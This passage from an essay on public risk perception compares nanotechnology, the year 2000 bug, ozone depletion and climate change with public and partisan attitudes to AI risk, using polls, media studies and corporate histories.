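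*Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss study, had found the usual pattern of the public worrying more than the experts. It included only 46 experts, not chosen at random, so it is weak evidence against the American result. Both results could also be correct, since the American public worried more than scientists about some risks and less about others.

Public attention to nanotechnology stayed low from 2006 to 2009. In 2006, 10% of Americans said they had heard a lot about it and 42% had heard nothing, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. The EPA's *Public Involvement Network News* reported that only 6% had heard a lot a year later, although the world market in goods made with nanotechnology was worth an estimated $50 billion. In 2009, 30% had heard a lot or some, the same share as three years earlier, according to the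 Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology*.

The news gave people little chance to learn about the risks of nanotechnology. Friedman and Egolf (2011), in *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, searched 29 American and British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. They found an average of 36.7 articles a year about the risks, or little more than one per outlet, and far more articles praising the benefits. About half of the articles on risk discussed scientific uncertainty, so scientists' doubts did appear in the little coverage there was.

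Campaigners who worried about nanotechnology mostly addressed officials. In November 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing tiny silver particles, such as food containers. Amazon and another retailer responded by removing the word "nanotechnology" from their product descriptions, which made the subject less visible but left the containers unchanged. Scheufele and colleagues note that hardly any of the public noticed.

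Nanotechnology also had no accident for the media to report. In March 2006, about 100 Germans fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but tests found that it contained no nanoparticles. Products such as tennis rackets and golf clubs did not frighten people. Researchers were among the sources Americans trusted most on nanotechnology, yet Scheufele thought they treated communication as an afterthought. Even trusted researchers have little influence on the public if they speak only to regulators and other scientists.

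### The year 2000 problem

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, but many remained in use. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from the last two digits of the current year would get 34 in 1999 and −65 in 2000.

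Quiggin (2004) writes in *The Y2K scare* that the year 2000 problem circulated as folklore among computer enthusiasts in the 1980s. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager warned the industry in a magazine article, "Doomsday 2000". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study for Congress in 1996, and in early 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate preparations. By then many people feared that chips inside lifts, power stations and aircraft would fail too, and Australian newspapers were running weekly columns on the bug.

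Official pressure helped turn the year 2000 problem from a technical complaint into a matter for company boards. American regulators reminded companies that they had to tell investors how prepared they were, and senators wrote hundreds of letters asking about it. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) calls the shift of responsibility from technicians to top managers crucial. Cost estimates are rough. The report puts American spending at about $100 billion and cites worldwide estimates of $320 billion and $500 billion.

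Americans became less concerned about the year 2000 computer problem as they heard more about it. Gallup (1999) found that between December 1998 and August 1999 the share who had heard a great deal about it rose from 39% to 64%, while the share who were concerned fell from 56% to 36%. Another Gallup poll found that by mid-December 1999 only 7% expected major problems, down from 34% a year before. Much of the later news was about repairs, so the coverage that kept people aware of the problem may also have reassured them.

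Nothing serious broke down on January 1, 2000, though some Medicare payments were late, a few credit card companies charged customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. Two days earlier, the Los Angeles Times (1999) had reported analysts' warnings that people would take a quiet weekend as proof that the preparations had been a waste. In January 2024, YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of the year 2000 problem. 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that was managed effectively.

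### Success or exaggeration

The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical beforehand, thinks most of it was wasted. His best evidence is that places that prepared little had no serious failures. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. He adds that consultants expected about a third of failures to occur during 1999, as programs began handling dates in 2000, but no critical system failed that year. He argues that for most systems, people could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

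The committee admitted that the calm abroad was surprising. It suggested that poorly prepared countries had learned from others' repairs, worked hard in the last two months, relied on multinational companies or set their clocks back. Some failures also went unreported, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee also found that experts had badly overestimated the failure rate of embedded chips. In late 1998 they had predicted that 2–3% would fail, but the rate in tests a year later was 0.001%.

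A quiet January in a well-prepared country is weak evidence about whether the bug was serious, as the odds calculation used for a company's warning shows. Suppose someone begins with a 50% belief that the bug was serious, and thinks a harmless bug would give a quiet January 99% of the time. If a serious bug would still give a quiet January 95% of the time after repairs, a quiet January in the United States lowers her belief only to 49%. In a country that had made few repairs, a serious bug might give a quiet January only 30% of the time, so a quiet January there should lower her belief to 23%. The committee's explanations imply that 30% is too low. If the right figure for Italy is 80%, her belief falls only to 45%.

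The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, the economist Quiggin still calls much of the effort a panic, but in the comments he accepts that repairs succeeded in large organisations whose essential systems depended on correct dates. One reader, who had worked on software for medical laboratories, described faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients. Quiggin's main objection is that small businesses, schools and offices with no such systems had to check everything, even their microwave ovens. The evidence seems to show that some repairs prevented real trouble and that a large part of the spending was unnecessary.

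The people who gave the warning knew the systems, and some of them also earned money from the repairs. Gartner, a consultancy that did much to spread concern, sold advice on the problem. That is a reason to check its estimates, and checking the figure for chips proved worthwhile. Officials also had a reason to overspend, since nobody would lose a job over an unnecessary repair, but a manager would be in trouble if he ignored the warnings and his payroll failed.

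Governments could have learned more about the year 2000 problem by leaving some unimportant systems unrepaired and recording what failed. According to Quiggin, no government made a serious evaluation afterwards. He contrasts the response to the year 2000 problem with the response to climate change, where decades of research have done much less to move governments to act. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date and a repair that anyone could order, and no industry depended on two-digit years for its income.

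## Ozone loss and climate change

Unlike the year 2000 problem, ozone loss and climate change came from products that large companies wanted to keep selling, and the companies disputed outside scientists' warnings about the damage. Governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first warning about spray cans. At least half of Americans have worried about climate change for most of the time since the late 1980s, but few have made it a priority, which makes it the closest parallel to AI.

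### The spray can boycott

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap and non-toxic. CFCs do not break down near the ground. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

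$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2 \qquad\qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland took their case to the public with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council. They told reporters that losing even 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott of and ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how manufacturers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and how a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

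DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was more polite. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company asked for a delay of two or three years while scientists settled the question, and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat.

In the 1970s, the average American household had 30 to 40 spray cans, according to National Geographic (2013). People who worried about ozone could easily switch to a roll-on deodorant. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977.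 Emissions therefore fell 41% before the federal ban took effect.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) writes that consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, but the EPA counted gas, not cans. Its figure would fall if a company put another propellant in the same can, even if people bought as many cans as before. Neither number shows how much of the fall came from worried shoppers and how much from companies preparing for a ban. The change also cost people very little. The EPA estimated that the ban might save consumers $58 million to $240 million, according to the CPSC, the federal product safety regulator.

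### The ozone hole

Public interest faded once CFCs had disappeared from most American spray cans, although refrigerators, air conditioners and foam still contained them. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had more than offset the effect of the American aerosol ban.

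In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Nobody had predicted this. NASA published images showing the depleted area as a circle around the South Pole, and it became known as the ozone hole. The area still contained some ozone, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a "hole" drew public attention in a way that a declining trend never could have.

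The ozone hole alarmed people before scientists could explain it. Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator, told senators in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Measurements that clearly implicated CFCs came out only after governments had signed the treaty.

In June 1986 two DuPont staff began a review, which concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September the company changed its position and supported international limits. It also had commercial reasons. CFCs were no longer very profitable, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skills to make them. But customers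 would not pay that much while CFCs were freely available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them.

Even then, Du Pont moved slowly. In 1987 its representatives told Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In March 1988 its chairman said it did not intend to halt production. An international panel then found that the ozone layer was also thinning over North America and Europe. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, the company promised to phase out the most damaging CFCs, as Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported.

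Some sceptics claimed that chemical companies had made up the ozone problem to sell substitutes, much as David Sacks now accuses AI companies of seeking rules that would enrich them. DuPont did expect to profit from regulation, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. That a company would gain from rules is therefore weak evidence that the danger is false. In DuPont's case, though, people did not have to rely on the company's claims, because university and government scientists had given the warning first.

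Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required a 50% cut in CFC production by about the end of the century. Governments tightened it repeatedly as the evidence improved, and by 2017 they had phased out 99% of the substances it controlled, according to Andersen and colleagues.

### Why ozone was an easier problem

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, argues that people understood ozone loss because it fitted images they already knew from popular culture. A shield with a hole in it is easy to picture. Ungar also calls ozone loss a "hot crisis", meaning that the danger felt immediate and was relevant to everyday life. Climate change had neither advantage. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything people do, so shoppers could not avoid it by switching products, as they could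 avoid ozone-depleting chemicals by choosing a different deodorant.

A memorable image can also mislead people. Mètode's *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* reports that eight in ten Spaniards think the ozone hole is the main physical cause of climate change. The hole is a separate problem, and although the CFCs that caused it also trap heat, carbon dioxide has caused far more of the warming.

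Sunstein's earlier article, *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), offers an explanation based on expected costs and benefits, with little role for images. American officials expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to exceed the costs by so much that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Some of the most influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, suggested that the United States would lose overall even if everyone complied. Sunstein claims only that politicians in both parties believed the treaty was a bad deal, not that those analyses were correct.

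The two explanations are compatible because the boycott helped to change the costs. It made CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to defend. Substitutes also mattered. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes the usual account, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty and companies then invented replacements. According to an article in Dialogue Earth, however, progress on alternatives had made regulation easier long before the treaty. DuPont's history supports parts of both accounts. Its chemists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but the company shelved them as too toxic or expensive until regulation made a market for them likely.

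By Sunstein's reasoning, AI resembles climate change more than ozone loss. AI companies say that one company slowing down by itself would achieve little, and no obvious safe substitute can do everything an advanced model does. People worried about AI can stop using chatbots, but this reduces the risk much less than giving up hairspray reduced ozone loss.

### Hansen and the oil companies

Global warming became major news in the United States on June 23, 1988, when James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99% certain that the planet was warming and that natural variation was not the cause. Much of the country was suffering from heat and drought, so reporters could connect his testimony to the weather. The share of Americans who had heard of the problem rose from 39% in 1986 to 74% in 1990, according to a review of polls by Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers.

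Benedick thinks some environmental groups hurt the climate cause by exaggerating, whereas ozone campaigners had generally avoided apocalyptic language. But the ozone campaign was less restrained than he remembers. In 1986 David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that without immediate cuts, an emergency would follow that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". Ozone campaigners won anyway, so it is hard to blame alarming language for the slow progress on climate change.

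Oil companies had known about the danger for years. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and its successor ExxonMobil. They contained 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003, of which 63% to 83% matched the warming later observed, within the margin of uncertainty. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as university and government scientists did.

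A vague projection can pass this test just by having a wide margin. Supran and colleagues therefore also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of someone who had predicted no warming at all:

$$\text{Skill} = 1-\frac{\text{error of the projection}}{\text{error of predicting no change}}$$

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than assuming constant temperatures scores zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67% to 75%, so their errors were a quarter to a third as large as the errors from that assumption.

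Exxon's managers had access to this work. One of the most accurate-looking graphs comes from a briefing that circulated widely among them in 1982. Yet in 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an audience in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years earlier. Supran and colleagues write that the company also overstated uncertainties and disparaged climate models, including the kind its own scientists were using successfully.

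*New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2023) quotes Supran calling the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that it has been falsely accused. Five of the 12 documents with projections were papers in scientific journals, so the company did not keep all its findings secret. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. None of this affects the comparison between projections and measured temperatures, and the contrast with Raymond's speech is hard to explain innocently.

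AI companies have mostly done the opposite, publishing warnings that critics call exaggerated. But outsiders can compare a company's public and private statements only if the private ones become public. Journalists did not uncover Exxon's memos until 2015, almost forty years after the first was written. Jacob Coxon's claim that AI executives express more fear in private than in public may take as long to check.

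### False balance

Companies that disputed climate science benefited from journalists' habit of giving opposing views equal weight. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published an analysis of 636 articles about global warming that had appeared in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural. Another 35% reported both but put more weight on the human contribution. The Boykoffs argued that balance had become a form of bias. Nearly all climate scientists agreed by then that people were contributing, but a reader would have thought they were evenly split.

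Newspapers have since largely given up this kind of balance. In 2021 Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues reported that about 90% of almost 5,000 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in five English-speaking countries described the human contribution to climate change accurately, though some conservative newspapers did worse. Balance may have lasted longer in coverage of policy. Rachel Wetts found in 2020 that American newspapers had been about twice as likely to cover a press release against action on climate change as one in favour.

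False balance is a weaker complaint about coverage of extinction from AI, because researchers disagree about it. Quoting one who fears it and one who doesn't gives readers a fair idea of the dispute. Quoting only Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and President Trump's word "hoax" would be more misleading, because it would leave out the many researchers who think extinction is unlikely but possible.

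### Decades of worry

Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried a great deal or a fair amount was 63% that year, 72% in 2000, 51% in 2011 and 66% in 2017. Worry fell after the recession of 2008 and later recovered, but it did not rise steadily, even as the evidence for warming became much stronger.

People have consistently ranked climate change low as a political priority. In an annual Pew Research Center survey, 38% of Americans said in 2007 that global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The figure fell to 25% in 2012, reached 52% in 2020 and was back to 37% in 2023, when climate change ranked 17th of 21 issues. Pew changed the wording from "global warming" to "climate change" during this period, so small changes in the figure mean little. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of voters in many countries, climate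 change also ranked low, at about tenth among the issues that would influence their vote.

In Pew Research Center's survey of autumn 2026, the overall figure of 41% for environment and climate policy hides an enormous difference between the parties:

| Pew Research Center, autumn 2026 | All voters | Voters who prefer Republicans | Voters who prefer Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and climate policy very important | 41% | 15% | 66% | 51 points |
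| AI very important | 44% | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
| Dislike leaders who support local data centers | 61% | 44% | 75% | 31 points |

Environment and climate policy ranks fifth among the 16 listed issues for voters who prefer Democrats and 14th for those who prefer Republicans. Many Democrats have made climate change a priority but hardly any Republicans have, so it is misleading to say that voters in general care little about it.

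A partisan issue like climate change can still produce laws. In 2022 Congress approved hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy without any Republican votes, but in 2025 Republicans repealed much of it with no Democratic support. People who want lasting rules on AI therefore have reason to worry about partisan division, even if one party makes the issue a high priority.

### How climate change became a party issue

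The division was not there from the start. Ronald Reagan supported the ozone treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Benedick recalls that some administration officials tried to weaken the American position late in the talks and suggested people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The public and Congress ridiculed them, and Reagan overruled them.

Climate change might have gone the same way. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 about half of the supporters of each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so. Most of the gap came from Democrats who had become convinced, as Republican opinion had changed only a little.

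Jon Krosnick and colleagues observed part of this change by surveying Americans before and after Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for a climate treaty in the autumn of 1997. National opinion barely changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew.

Researchers offer two main explanations for why the parties kept moving apart. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap blame an organised campaign by conservative think tanks, which published many reports in the 1990s that questioned the science and opposed the Kyoto treaty. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of news coverage, put more weight on Democratic politicians. They found many statements by Democrats in favour of action and relatively few by Republicans who denied the problem. They argue that Republican voters became sceptical largely in reaction to the Democrats' message. Both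 explanations could be true, since think tanks can supply arguments to people who already have a reason to want them.

### Whether AI is going the same way

There are some signs of a similar division over AI. Like the figures on global warming between 1997 and 2008, the YouGov figures on fear that AI will end humanity show a large rise among liberals and almost no change among conservatives. Trump has also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which invites his supporters to treat them alike.

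But Republicans and Democrats are much less divided on AI than on climate change. The 20-point gap in Pew's survey is well under half the gap on the environment, and may partly reflect Democrats' dissatisfaction with the current government. About three times as many Republicans dislike leaders for supporting local data centers as like them for it, although 42% don't mind either way. Most Republicans in the ABC poll wanted more federal regulation of AI, a month after Trump's "hoax" posts. And neither party has yet made AI a signature issue, the way Democrats had with climate change by the time Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006.

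The two explanations of the climate division give different reasons for concern about AI. If McCright and Dunlap are right, the main danger is a well-funded campaign to persuade conservatives that AI risk is invented. If Merkley and Stecula are right, Republicans could turn against AI safety even without such a campaign, because prominent Democrats talk about it most. Researchers could test the second explanation now by checking whether Republicans who read a warning about AI from a Democratic senator are less worried about it than Republicans who read no warning.

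Pollsters will need to report results by party to notice such a change. If AI became as partisan as the environment, with 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters calling it very important, the overall figure would fall only from 44% to about 41%.
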